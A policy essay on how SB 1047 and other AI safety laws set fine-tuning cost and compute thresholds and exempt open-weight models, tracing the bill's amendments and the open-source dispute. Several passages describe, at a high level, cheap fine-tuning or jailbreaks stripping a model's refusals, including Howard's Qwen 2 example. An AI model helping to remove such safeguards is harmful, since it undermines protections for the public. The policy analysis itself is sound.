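# Fine-tuning cost thresholds and open-source exemptions in AI safety law

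## Fine-tuning, released weights and the case for an exemption

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output, and usually costs a small fraction of what the original training did. Laws on powerful AI models place duties such as safety testing and incident reporting on the companies that train them, so drafters have to decide how the law applies when someone else fine-tunes one of these models. Several laws and bills set an exemption threshold, in money or computing power, below which the person fine-tuning the model has no duties. Some exempt openly released models altogether.

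Suppose a large company spends $100 million training a model and then publishes the weights for anyone to download. A six-person firm that writes software for veterinary clinics downloads them, rents chips, spends $4,200 training the model on clinical notes and journals, and sells the result. A year later, a stranger uses the firm's version to write malware, which the company's own version would have refused to do. The company never saw the firm's version, and the firm didn't know how the company had tested the original. Lawmakers have to decide in advance whether the company, the firm, both or neither has a duty to check. The company is usually called the original developer, its model the base model, and the firm a downstream developer.

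### What fine-tuning changes

Training adjusts a large set of numbers, arranged in a fixed architecture, by exposing them to a large amount of data (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). Developers train language models in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses trillions of words and produces a raw model that is good at predicting text. In the second, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good answers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this second stage as the one that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from this stage.

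A downstream developer takes the original developer's finished weights and adjusts them with a similar training procedure, using a much smaller set of examples. The veterinary firm inherits everything the $100 million paid for, but it can also disrupt some of it. The model's refusals are stored in the same weights as its knowledge of canine kidney disease, and *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that a developer may weaken a model's safeguards without intending to.

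Legal definitions follow the technical one fairly closely. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a trained model "by exposing it to additional data". The bill also had a broader term, "post-training modification", which covered giving a model tools, removing its safeguards or building it into other software. The difference matters for thresholds because a firm may make a base model far more useful, and perhaps more dangerous, by adding software that lets it browse the web and run programs. This uses no training compute, so a threshold on fine-tuning will not cover the change.

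Distillation is closely related to fine-tuning. A developer trains one model, the student, on a large number of answers produced by a strong model, the teacher. The student gains a good part of the teacher's ability at much lower cost. Distillation is a form of fine-tuning if the student is an existing model, and initial training if the student starts from random numbers. Either way, the student's developer needs only the teacher's outputs, not its weights, so closed models can serve as teachers too.

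### What releasing the weights does

Most companies that keep their weights private sell access through an API, a connection to a model running on the company's servers, and some let customers fine-tune the model that way. The company still holds the only copy of the weights, so it can inspect a customer's training data, cap the amount of training, and close the account if something looks wrong.

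Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control over how the model is used. Anyone with the file can copy it, run it on their own machines, and train it further without telling anyone. The developer can delete its own copy and post a correction, but it can't change or shut down the other copies. To account for this, the California Legislature limited its requirement that developers be able to shut down their models to models and derivatives "controlled by" the developer.

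Open release has benefits, including for safety. Original developers lack the staff and specialist knowledge to adapt a model to every trade, so outsiders do that work. Williams and colleagues add that a downstream developer with the weights may be better equipped to find and fix the risks of its own modifications than one who fine-tuned through an API. The veterinary firm can run any test it likes on its model, though it may not know how.

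The models people can download keep improving. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Data Insights* (2026) that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Each stronger base model gives a $4,200 fine-tuning project a better starting point, but the fine-tuner's budget does not reflect the improvement.

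### Counting compute and putting a price on it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. It differs from a chip's speed, which is the number of operations the chip performs per second. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip rated at 312 trillion operations a second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Multiplying that weekly figure by the number of chips and the number of weeks gives the training compute.

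Developers can also estimate it before they start. A common rule of thumb is six operations for every weight and every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A model with 400 billion weights that trains on 42 trillion tokens takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26 operations.

If the veterinary firm then fine-tunes that model on 1.75 billion tokens, the same calculation gives 4.2 × 10^21, about 1/24,000 of the original figure.

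SB 1047 implies a convenient rate for converting operations into dollars. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, which works out to $1 per 10^18 operations. At that rate, the firm's fine-tuning costs $4,200, and a $10 million budget buys 10^25 operations.

Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, assuming an Nvidia H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they called rather optimistic. Market rents are higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price at $3.53. At those rents, the $70 million estimate rises to $107 million and $137 million, or $1.07 to $1.37 per 10^18 operations. The composite price in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite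 Index methodology*, $2.82 an hour, falls between those two rents.

The $70 million figure implies that each chip runs at about 70% of its rated speed. Many training runs manage closer to 40%, which would raise the one-dollar rate to around $2 or $2.50. Newer chips lower the rate. Epoch AI found in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. The one-dollar rate is therefore probably right to within a factor of two or three, which is precise enough to show that a $4,200 project falls below a $10 million threshold, but not that a $9 million run does.

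The same trend makes dollar thresholds and compute thresholds diverge. If computing keeps getting cheaper, larger and larger training runs will fall under a fixed dollar threshold, while smaller and smaller firms will be able to afford enough computing to reach a fixed compute threshold. If a legislature writes both thresholds into a statute, they will match for only a year or two.

The 10^26 threshold also separates out the strongest models less neatly than it once seemed to. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took no more than 10^26 operations, and *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on LessWrong, reported a clarification that this includes the later stages of training. SB 1047 applied its fine-tuning rule only to base models above the threshold. Under such a rule, someone could spend any amount on fine-tuning a very capable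 model whose original training stayed below 10^26, and the fine-tuning rule would not apply.

### Why spare the small spenders

Part of the case for an exemption is the number of people and organisations a regulator might otherwise have to supervise. Williams and colleagues report that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others. They also report that the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows customers to modify models, grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. They describe a population that ranges from individuals and academics to multinationals. A regulator would need a very large staff to supervise more than a small fraction of them.

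Evaluations would also be expensive for the firms. Testing whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon requires specialists, who are scarce. For the veterinary firm, a single serious evaluation could cost more than the whole fine-tuning project. Williams and colleagues expect that some small developers would leave the market and others would ignore the rule and hope nobody noticed. Heim and Koessler similarly argue that developers fine-tune the same base model repeatedly, so a duty to recount the compute and perhaps redo the evaluations each time would be extremely burdensome.

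Small developers also know too little about what they are modifying. They have the weights but probably not the training data, the test results or the reasons behind the safeguards. They may not know how much compute went into the base model, which is a legal problem if the threshold is a fraction of that amount. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, quotes a clause from an earlier draft that would have made original developers give fine-tuners enough information to tell whether they had crossed the threshold. He explained that the original developers should report their operations "so we can divide by four".

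The last belief is that a small budget adds little capability. Heim and Koessler say fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the compute used in pretraining. The largest share they knew of was about 14%, apart from a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took twice as much compute as its pretraining. They also see the correlation between compute and cost as an advantage of compute thresholds, because it lets regulators focus on the richest developers and leave start-ups and universities alone.

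These arguments are persuasive, but they support an exemption only if small spending adds little danger, the original developer can be held responsible for the danger that remains, and regulators can measure spending that developers can't easily disguise. Any one of these assumptions could fail even if the other two hold.

Low spending on fine-tuning may not mean that a modification adds little danger. The usual argument for using compute as a measure of risk is that more compute lowers a model's error in predicting text, lower error goes with greater capability, and greater capability goes with greater risk. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these relationships is loose and call compute a "very crude proxy". The research behind the first one concerns pretraining, and they recommend leaving fine-tuning out of the count because no comparable scaling law relates fine-tuning compute to the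 resulting capability. If that is right, a low fine-tuning bill is weak evidence that a modification is harmless. A downstream developer can also increase the danger by removing safeguards, without making the model more capable. Williams and colleagues count it as a drawback of thresholds based on cost or compute that they miss cheap modifications that may still increase risk.

The case for exempting fine-tuners assumes that the original developer can answer for the remaining risks. This is plausible for a closed model, but the developer of an open model has to take nearly all its precautions before release. It can fine-tune the model as an attacker would, examine the results, and leave a margin for what outsiders may add. Williams and colleagues favour duties of roughly this kind, but they doubt that any developer can foresee every modification, and they consider many other possible duties,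 such as monitoring or vetting customers, impractical once the weights are public. The original developer may also be out of reach. Z.ai, for example, is a Chinese company, so a California regulator that exempts a local fine-tuner of its model may have nobody to hold responsible.

**Spending can be measured and is hard to disguise.** Heim and Koessler think this holds for compute, because a developer who trains with less of it gets a weaker model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) are less confident in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, and give examples that cause problems for any threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model, but this left out the cost of training R1, the stronger model from which V3 had learned by distillation. A developer could also publish a half-trained model, resume training it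 as a free public resource, and count only the second half of the work.

Casper and colleagues would close the second gap by counting anything the same developer had openly released in, say, the previous six months, and by treating formal partners as one developer. Two companies without a contract could presumably still pass a model back and forth. They would also let either a cost limit or a compute limit trigger the rules. SB 1047 covered only models that exceeded both, so a developer could avoid it by keeping a model under one of them.

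The California Legislature also left developers some room on price, telling them to value their compute at the average market price of cloud computing as they reasonably assessed it. At the two H100 rental prices from October 2026, running the same chips for the same number of hours could cost $9 million or $11.6 million, which would put it below or above a $10 million threshold.

### Three kinds of exemption

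A spending threshold is one of several ways to exempt people from an AI safety law. An exemption by spending depends on how much money or compute went into the modification. An exemption by size depends on the company, usually on its revenue. An exemption by openness depends on whether anyone can download the released weights. People often confuse these exemptions, perhaps because they are picturing a hobbyist who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home and posts the result, and who qualifies for all three.

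A spending threshold and a revenue test can treat the same developer differently. If a bank with $20 billion in revenue carried out the veterinary firm's $4,200 project, it would be exempt under the spending threshold but not the revenue test. A start-up with no revenue that spent $20 million of its investors' money on one fine-tuning run would be exempt under the revenue test but not the spending threshold. An openness exemption depends on whether a developer releases its model, regardless of its spending or revenue. In its broadest form, it would exempt the large company that published the original $100 million model, but not the veterinary firm if the firm kept its own version private.

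Company size is easy to check and gives some indication of who can afford compliance, so legislators like it, but Williams and colleagues rate it a poor proxy for risk. California used it in SB 53, the narrower law that followed the veto of SB 1047. Committee staff at the California State Assembly explained that amendments had added a revenue test of $100 million to the existing compute threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". A later Assembly analysis lists an increase to $500 million among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. That increase would have removed a company with $300 million in revenue from the large-developer category even if its models stayed the same.

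## How California's SB 1047 set its $10 million line

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and legislators amended it at least nine times before passing it at the end of August. The early versions made the original developer responsible for every modified copy of its model, no matter how much someone else had spent modifying it. Legislators added a compute threshold for fine-tuning in June and the $10 million threshold in August. Responsibility passed to the fine-tuner only if it exceeded both, and at 2024 prices, reaching the compute threshold cost about $30 million.

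### Drafts without a threshold

The bill placed duties on the developer of a "covered model", which at first meant any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train or was likely to perform about as well as one that did. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes the March version. Unless the developer could rule out hazardous capabilities, it had to put reasonable safeguards in place before release to stop people from using the model or a derivative of it to cause a critical harm. A capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model.

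Critical harms were very large ones, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If a stranger used the veterinary firm's model to write ordinary malware, the bill would not have applied to the damage.

The April 16 text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined a derivative model as a modified or unmodified copy of another model, or a combination of a model with other software. It excluded only "an entirely independently trained" model, so no amount of further training turned a derivative into a new model. If a company had downloaded a covered model and spent $500 million improving it, the result would still have been a derivative, and whoever trained the original would still have had the duty to safeguard it.

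The original developer also had to provide "reasonable requirements" to people who made derivatives, which presumably meant licence terms. Fine-tuners had hardly any duties, because the main obligations did not apply to derivatives. In effect, the early drafts put no upper limit on either the fine-tuners' exemption or the original developer's responsibility.

### From a percentage to a fixed number

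Legislators set the first limit on June 5. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that a model would no longer count as a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the compute used to train the original. For the smallest covered model, at 10^26 operations, the limit was 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or about $25 million at $1 per 10^18 operations. For a model trained with ten times as much compute, it was about $250 million.

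This was the draft that required original developers to tell fine-tuners enough to work out where that 25% lay.

The June amendments also narrowed the definition of a covered model. Legislators removed the April clause about similar performance, so the definition could no longer cover a very capable model that took less than 10^26 operations to train. They added a requirement that the training compute cost more than $100 million. Because the fine-tuning rule applied only to covered base models, the narrower definition exempted some fine-tuners.

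The percentage lasted about two weeks. In an analysis for its June 18 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) set out amendments replacing it with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. Responsibility for a modified model stayed with the original developer below that threshold and switched to the fine-tuner above it.

The committee's amendments also removed the duty to inform fine-tuners, and the Legislature never restored it. Because the threshold was a fixed number, a fine-tuner could tell from its own compute records alone whether it had crossed it. But the fine-tuner also had to know whether the base model was covered, which depended on the original developer's compute and costs. The final bill provided an indirect way to find out, since it required developers of covered models to publish a redacted copy of their safety protocol.

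The committee also found a loophole in the old definition of a derivative, which did not require the copy to belong to someone else. A company could have trained a model, copied it unchanged to different machines, and claimed that the copy was an exempt derivative. The amendments replaced "derivative model" with "covered model derivative" and made developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives.

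### The committee's doubts about its own number

In its analysis, the committee acknowledges a weakness in the new threshold. It notes that fine-tuning takes far less compute than initial training, and that 3 × 10^25 operations is nearly a third of the compute used to train the smallest covered model. The original developer would have to guarantee the model's safety against any amount of fine-tuning up to that threshold, and the committee writes that "it is not clear that this is possible."

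To show the scale of the problem, the committee compared the amount of data used to train GPT-4 with the amount needed to change a model's behaviour through fine-tuning. According to leaked specifications, which the committee warned might be unreliable, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI said its models' behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens. That is one token of fine-tuning for every 65 million tokens of original training.

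The difference is even more striking in dollars. For a model with 400 billion weights, fine-tuning on 200,000 tokens takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^5) = 4.8 × 10^17 operations,

or about 50 cents' worth of computing at $1 per 10^18. The threshold was about $30 million. A change in behaviour is not necessarily a dangerous one, so the comparison doesn't prove that the threshold was 60 million times too high. But it does suggest that the committee had no evidence connecting 3 × 10^25 operations with the point at which a modified model becomes a different risk.

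SB 1047 let a new Frontier Model Division reset both compute thresholds starting in 2027, as evidence came in about how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe.

This created a different problem for small fine-tuners. In July the fine-tuning threshold still depended only on compute, as summaries by the law firms Orrick (2024) and Foley & Lardner (2024) show. The $100 million cost test applied to the base model, so it did not protect fine-tuners. If the Division had concluded that a few thousand dollars of fine-tuning could make a covered model dangerous, it could have lowered the threshold to cover that amount of fine-tuning, and the veterinary firm would have become a developer with the same duties as the company that trained the original model.

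### The August amendments

The Assembly's Appropriations Committee approved the bill with further amendments on August 15, 11 to 3, and the Assembly adopted the new text on August 19, according to the bill history at Plural (2024). Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, called the $10 million figure a "permanent fine-tuning threshold". Anyone who used less than $10 million of compute to fine-tune a covered model would not be a developer and would have no obligations. No agency could change the amount.

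Legislators also clarified whose spending counted toward the threshold. An open model's developer may have fine-tuned it before release, using an amount of compute that outsiders don't know. Calvin wrote that a downstream developer would have obligations only if its own fine-tuning met the full threshold.

Several firms might try to evade the rule by splitting a large project between them. Calvin expected common-law standards to prevent people from coordinating their runs in this way. The bill's text offers some support, because it defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". But suppose four unrelated companies, without coordinating, each spent $20 million fine-tuning the previous one's version. Together they would add 8 × 10^25 operations, most of what the smallest covered model took to train, yet none of them would be a developer under the bill.

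Converted at $1 per 10^18 operations, the successive versions put the threshold here:

| Text | What made the fine-tuner responsible | Cost for a base model of 10^26 operations | Cost for a base model of 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 16 | Nothing | No threshold | No threshold |
| June 5 | More than 25% of the base model's compute | $25 million | $250 million |
| June 20 | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | $30 million | $30 million |
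| August 19 | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million | $30 million | $30 million |

Replacing the percentage with a fixed number changed little for the smallest covered models but a lot for larger ones. It also reduced the original developer's exposure, since the developer of a 10^27 model would no longer be responsible for a version that someone else had spent $200 million fine-tuning.

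### The final definitions

The final text of SB 1047 covered a model if a developer either trained it with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or created it by fine-tuning an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Market prices at the start of training or fine-tuning determined both costs.

SB 1047 defined a "developer" as a person who performed the initial training of a covered model in either of those ways. The definition also included large-scale fine-tuning of a derivative, so a company could not avoid being a developer by starting from someone else's modified copy.

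A "covered model derivative" could be an unmodified copy, a copy with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning, a copy combined with other software, or a copy with fine-tuning below the threshold. Only the fine-tuning category had a spending limit. A company could spend $50 million connecting a model to tools and other programs without fine-tuning it, and the result would still be a derivative and the company would have no duties under the bill.

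The fine-tuning category also contains what looks like a drafting mistake. It covers a copy whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. The drafters seem to have copied the dollar clause from the definition of a covered model without reversing it. Read literally, a cheaply fine-tuned copy is neither a covered model nor a derivative:

| Fine-tuning compute | Costs $10 million or less | Costs more than $10 million |
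|---|---|---|
| Below 3 × 10^25 operations | Derivative as intended; neither if read literally | Derivative |
| Above 3 × 10^25 operations | Derivative as intended; neither if read literally | New covered model |

Read literally, the bill would have given nobody duties for the veterinary firm's $4,200 version, unless combining it with other software brought it back into the definition. The bill's supporters clearly did not intend this. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model, and Mowshowitz writes in *Guide to SB 1047* that the original developer remains responsible for cheap fine-tunes.

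Lawyers who summarised the bill had trouble with the clause. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) repeated the "exceeds $10 million" wording. Inside Global Tech gave the threshold for fine-tuned derivatives as at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which is the test for a new covered model. A court would probably have followed the intended meaning, since the bill required courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. Still, the mistake affected the category that would have contained nearly every fine-tuned model.

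### What each side owed below the threshold

A fine-tuner below the threshold would have had none of a developer's duties, such as testing its model, writing a safety protocol, hiring an auditor or reporting incidents. The section-by-section summary mentions one remaining duty, that contractors working for a covered developer could not retaliate against whistleblowers. Ordinary negligence law would still have applied, so someone harmed by the veterinary firm's carelessness could have sued.

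Before training its model, the original developer had to write a safety and security protocol with a testing procedure that covered derivatives, such as the firm's version, as well as the model itself. The protocol had to describe in detail how the tests assessed the risks of later modifications, including the chance that someone would use the model to create another covered model.

Before releasing a model, a developer had to take "reasonable care" to implement safeguards that would prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and to make harms traceable to the model or derivative that caused them. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable such a harm.

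Reasonable care means the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. In August legislators substituted it for "reasonable assurance" because, according to Calvin, models can behave unexpectedly and developers can't foresee every harm. A court would have looked at the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The developer of an open model would probably have had difficulty showing reasonable care if it had never tried to remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning. The bill did not require the developer to test the veterinary firm's version, which it might not know existed.

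Several other duties applied only to models the developer controlled. In the April draft, a full shutdown covered all copies and derivatives in the custody, control or possession of "a person", without specifying which person. The final text required developers to be able to shut down only the models and derivatives they controlled, so the copy on the veterinary firm's machines was exempt. The same limit applied to cybersecurity protections and to the requirement to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

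SB 1047 would have voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. The original developer could presumably still have used a licence to prohibit dangerous modifications, but it could not have made fine-tuners pay for the developer's own failure to take reasonable care.

If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the covered model, and up to 30% for later violations. These limits did not depend on how much the fine-tuner had spent. For a $100 million model, they were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, plus any damages.

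The bill excluded harms that the developer did not cause or materially enable by creating, storing, using or releasing the model. In Calvin's example, a malicious actor modifies a safe model to make it dangerous. The original developer would not be liable if the actor could have made an equally dangerous model from scratch just as easily.

### Which threshold mattered

Supporters usually described the threshold as $10 million, but the compute requirement was harder to meet. At the one-dollar rate, it cost

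(3 × 10^25) ÷ 10^18 × $1 = $30 million.

Ten million dollars bought only 10^25 operations, a third of the bill's compute threshold. A company that spent $12 million or $29 million on fine-tuning would have passed the dollar threshold but not the compute threshold, so it would have had no obligations under the bill.

The $30 million figure depends on the price of computing. Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate implies about $21 million. The two H100 rental prices from October 2026 imply $32 million or $41 million, or more if the chips run less efficiently than assumed. Under each of these estimates, the compute test would have set the threshold.

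The dollar test would have become the stricter of the two once the price fell below about 33 cents per 10^18 operations, because 3 × 10^25 operations would then cost less than $10 million. If prices followed Epoch AI's estimate that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, they would fall from one dollar to 33 cents in a little under three years. Mowshowitz expected this to happen by January 2027. H100 rents have not followed that trend, although newer chips may offer cheaper computing.

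After that point, the exempt amount of fine-tuning would have grown as computing got cheaper. Annual increases to the $10 million and $100 million thresholds in the bill's covered-model definition, starting in January 2026 and tied to California's consumer price index, would have raised it a little more. If inflation were 3% a year and computing per dollar grew 49% a year, the adjusted threshold would cover about eight times as many operations after five years.

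### What could change after January 2027

In August legislators dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division and gave its power over thresholds to California's existing Government Operations Agency. The agency would have to issue regulations updating the compute thresholds for initial training and fine-tuning by January 1, 2027, and every year afterwards. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have to approve the regulations before they took effect. Its members would include people from the open-source community, the AI industry and AI safety, and experts on weapons and cybersecurity. If the agency issued no regulation, the original compute figures would remain in force.

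The agency had to consider how much compute had gone into models likely to cause critical harm, which thresholds federal rules used, and what academics, companies and the open-source community advised. It could not change the dollar thresholds, because that required the Legislature to pass another law.

This left the agency with more power than the word "permanent" suggests. At $1 per 10^18 operations, it could have brought companies spending between $10 million and $30 million under the rules by lowering the fine-tuning threshold from 3 × 10^25 to 10^25 operations, or exempted companies spending up to $100 million by raising it to 10^26. But it could not have covered the veterinary firm, because even a compute threshold of zero would have left companies spending less than $10 million exempt.

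If the price fell below 33 cents, the agency could only have made the rule more lenient. Lowering the compute threshold would have had no effect, since the dollar test would exempt more people than the compute test did. Mowshowitz expected the agency to be in this position from the start. The committee had given the regulator its power in June partly so that it could respond to evidence that small amounts of fine-tuning make models unsafe, but the August amendment ruled out that response for any project under $10 million.

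### Passage and veto

The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1, before it contained any fine-tuning threshold. The Assembly passed the amended bill on August 28 by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved it the next day by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

Governor Gavin Newsom received the bill on September 9 and vetoed it on September 29 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*, 2024). In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms earlier, while legislators could still change the text.

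## The dispute over whether SB 1047's line protected open source

Wiener pointed to the $10 million threshold as evidence that he had listened to open-source developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, reports that he also cited the amendments limiting key duties to models the developer controlled. Many open-source developers opposed the bill anyway.

The dispute arose partly because "open source" included people with opposite interests in the threshold. Firms that fine-tune downloaded models want it as high as possible because they have no duties below it, while companies that publish base models want it low because they remain responsible for outsiders' fine-tuning below it.

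### Answering for a stranger's version

Meta had a lot to lose because it published the weights of its Llama models. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, wrote to Wiener objecting to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Critics feared that liability would stop companies like Meta from releasing weights. That would hurt the many start-ups that can't afford to train their own models, as Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains. Even a generous exemption for fine-tuning wouldn't help these start-ups if they had no strong model to fine-tune.

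Jeremy Howard runs the research lab Answer.AI and helped develop the practice of fine-tuning general language models. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024) compared the Chinese model Qwen 2 with a version that outsiders had fine-tuned for about 0.03% of the original training time. The original denied that China held Uyghurs in detention camps, while the fine-tuned version described the camps and estimated that they had held a million people or more. The bill's threshold was then 25% of the base model's compute, more than 800 times the share these outsiders had used, so Howard concluded that the original developer would be responsible for the new behaviour.

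Howard thought this made open release impossible, because a developer can't show before release that a model will stay safe if anyone can change its behaviour in a few hours on one modest computer. A company that runs a chatbot can screen its inputs and outputs, but Howard saw no equivalent safeguard for released weights.

The bill's supporters answered that it never required a guarantee. The final text required reasonable care, and only against critical harms. Howard's example shows how cheaply fine-tuning can change what a model will say, but not that the same fine-tuning would have enabled Qwen 2 to design a pathogen. A developer can therefore remove a model's refusals itself and test what the model can do without them.

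Mowshowitz argued that because nobody knew how to prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, developers should test a model on the assumption that some users will jailbreak it. The same reasoning applies to cheap fine-tuning. If a stranger can remove a model's safeguards for a few hundred dollars, those safeguards should count for very little in deciding whether the weights are safe to publish.

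If that test shows that the stripped-down model can't help anybody cause mass casualties, the developer can publish it. If the model can help, but no more than a search engine would, the bill's exclusions apply and the developer can still publish. But if the model gives serious help that people couldn't get elsewhere, the developer probably can't publish the weights and still claim to have taken reasonable care, though it might still sell access through an API.

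Supporters accepted that the bill would lead developers to withhold the weights of some models. Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues, a group of more than 20 professors joined by other researchers and students, backed the bill in a letter to Newsom, *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*. They wrote that liability would lead developers to hold back weights when the risks were "real and unreasonable", and they considered this a benefit. Mowshowitz similarly argued that if the bill hampered open models more than closed ones, it would be because open models were more dangerous.

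Both sides therefore made similar predictions. Opponents wrote in the R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* that the bill would gradually phase out open models near the frontier. That prediction seems fair if new models keep gaining dangerous abilities and nobody invents safeguards that survive fine-tuning. In May 2024 the effect still looked distant. Wiener (2024) wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that even the most powerful models lacked the hazardous capabilities the bill targeted, and that the next generation probably would too.

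The reply is weaker on how much later fine-tuning a developer had to anticipate. A developer can inexpensively test what happens when someone removes a model's refusals, but testing what a skilled team could add with $25 million of fine-tuning might cost $25 million. The Assembly committee had doubted that anyone could vouch for a model's safety across that range. The reasonable care standard made the duty easier to meet but left open how much of the range a developer had to examine.

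Wiener sometimes made the original developer's position sound safer than it was. He told reporters that developers weren't responsible if someone tweaked an open model into what was effectively a different one, according to MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024). This was true only above the bill's fine-tuning thresholds. If someone had spent $4,200 turning a covered model into a weapons adviser, the bill would still have treated the result as a version of the original, however differently it behaved.

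Wiener (2024) also argued, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, that the responsibility already existed, because anyone harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer for negligence. He noted that SB 1047, by contrast, allowed only the attorney general to sue. Mowshowitz used this point against the critics, arguing that negligent releases were already unlawful and that the bill left all other releases lawful.

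The bill would have changed more than the dilemma implies. In his May letter, Wiener had called this area of law "new and unsettled", and SB 1047 would have settled part of it by stating that the duty of care extended to cheaply modified copies. It would also have required developers to publish a safety plan that a court could hold against them. A company deciding whether to publish weights could reasonably worry more about an explicit duty than about one that no court had yet applied to AI.

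### Regulating the tool or its use

Many critics thought the bill targeted the wrong people. Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared AI models in *TIME* to electric motors. A motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its manufacturer can't guarantee that nobody will build the bomb. Ng wanted legislators to regulate the blender and the bomb rather than the motor. Similarly, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) wrote in a *Fortune* commentary that no developer, least of all a novice, could foresee every use of a model.

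In a joint letter to Wiener, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) gave the example of a word processor, whose developer can't promise that nobody will type a ransom note with it. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI is a non-profit that trains and publishes open models.

These analogies work as objections to a law that punishes developers for any crime committed with their products, but SB 1047 was much narrower. A ransom note isn't a critical harm, and a kidnapper can write one without a word processor. The bill also didn't require developers to predict every use. Wiener described the duty as testing for "a handful of extremely hazardous capabilities", such as helping to build a biological weapon. A motor manufacturer would have a comparable duty only if one of its motors made it much easier to kill thousands of people.

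Russell and colleagues also asked what "application" a regulator is supposed to regulate when a criminal uses a model to cause mass harm. The criminal has no product to inspect or licence to revoke. They agreed that people who deploy AI dangerously should be liable, but wanted the developer to bear some responsibility too, because it may be better able to prevent the harm. Relying on the user's liability also makes compensation difficult, since someone who causes $500 million of damage probably can't pay for it.

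Open weights make rules on use harder to enforce, because the authorities may never learn who is running a downloaded copy. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave an example in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), a reply to Li that Wiener's office helped to arrange. He described an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms of use prohibited this, but the developer could no longer withdraw the model.

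Howard gave very different examples of harm, including Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that wrongly cut people's welfare payments using a fairly simple algorithm. A use-based law suits that case well because the agency was easy to identify and the harm came from how it used the software. SB 1047 would have done nothing about it. Ng's example of a good law, a Senate bill against non-consensual sexual deepfakes, also targets people whom a victim may be able to identify and sue. A state could have both kinds of law, and the academics wrote that SB 1047 wouldn't have prevented rules on use.

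Use-based rules also threaten the exemption that the $10 million threshold gave small fine-tuners. Howard's proposal would have protected open release by applying the bill to deployed systems, but it would also have counted the compute of every model inside them, including fine-tuned and merged ones. If the veterinary firm built its product on a base model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the product would exceed the compute threshold at launch. The six-person firm would then have to show that its system was safe, while the company that published the weights would have no duties.

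### How much danger a release adds

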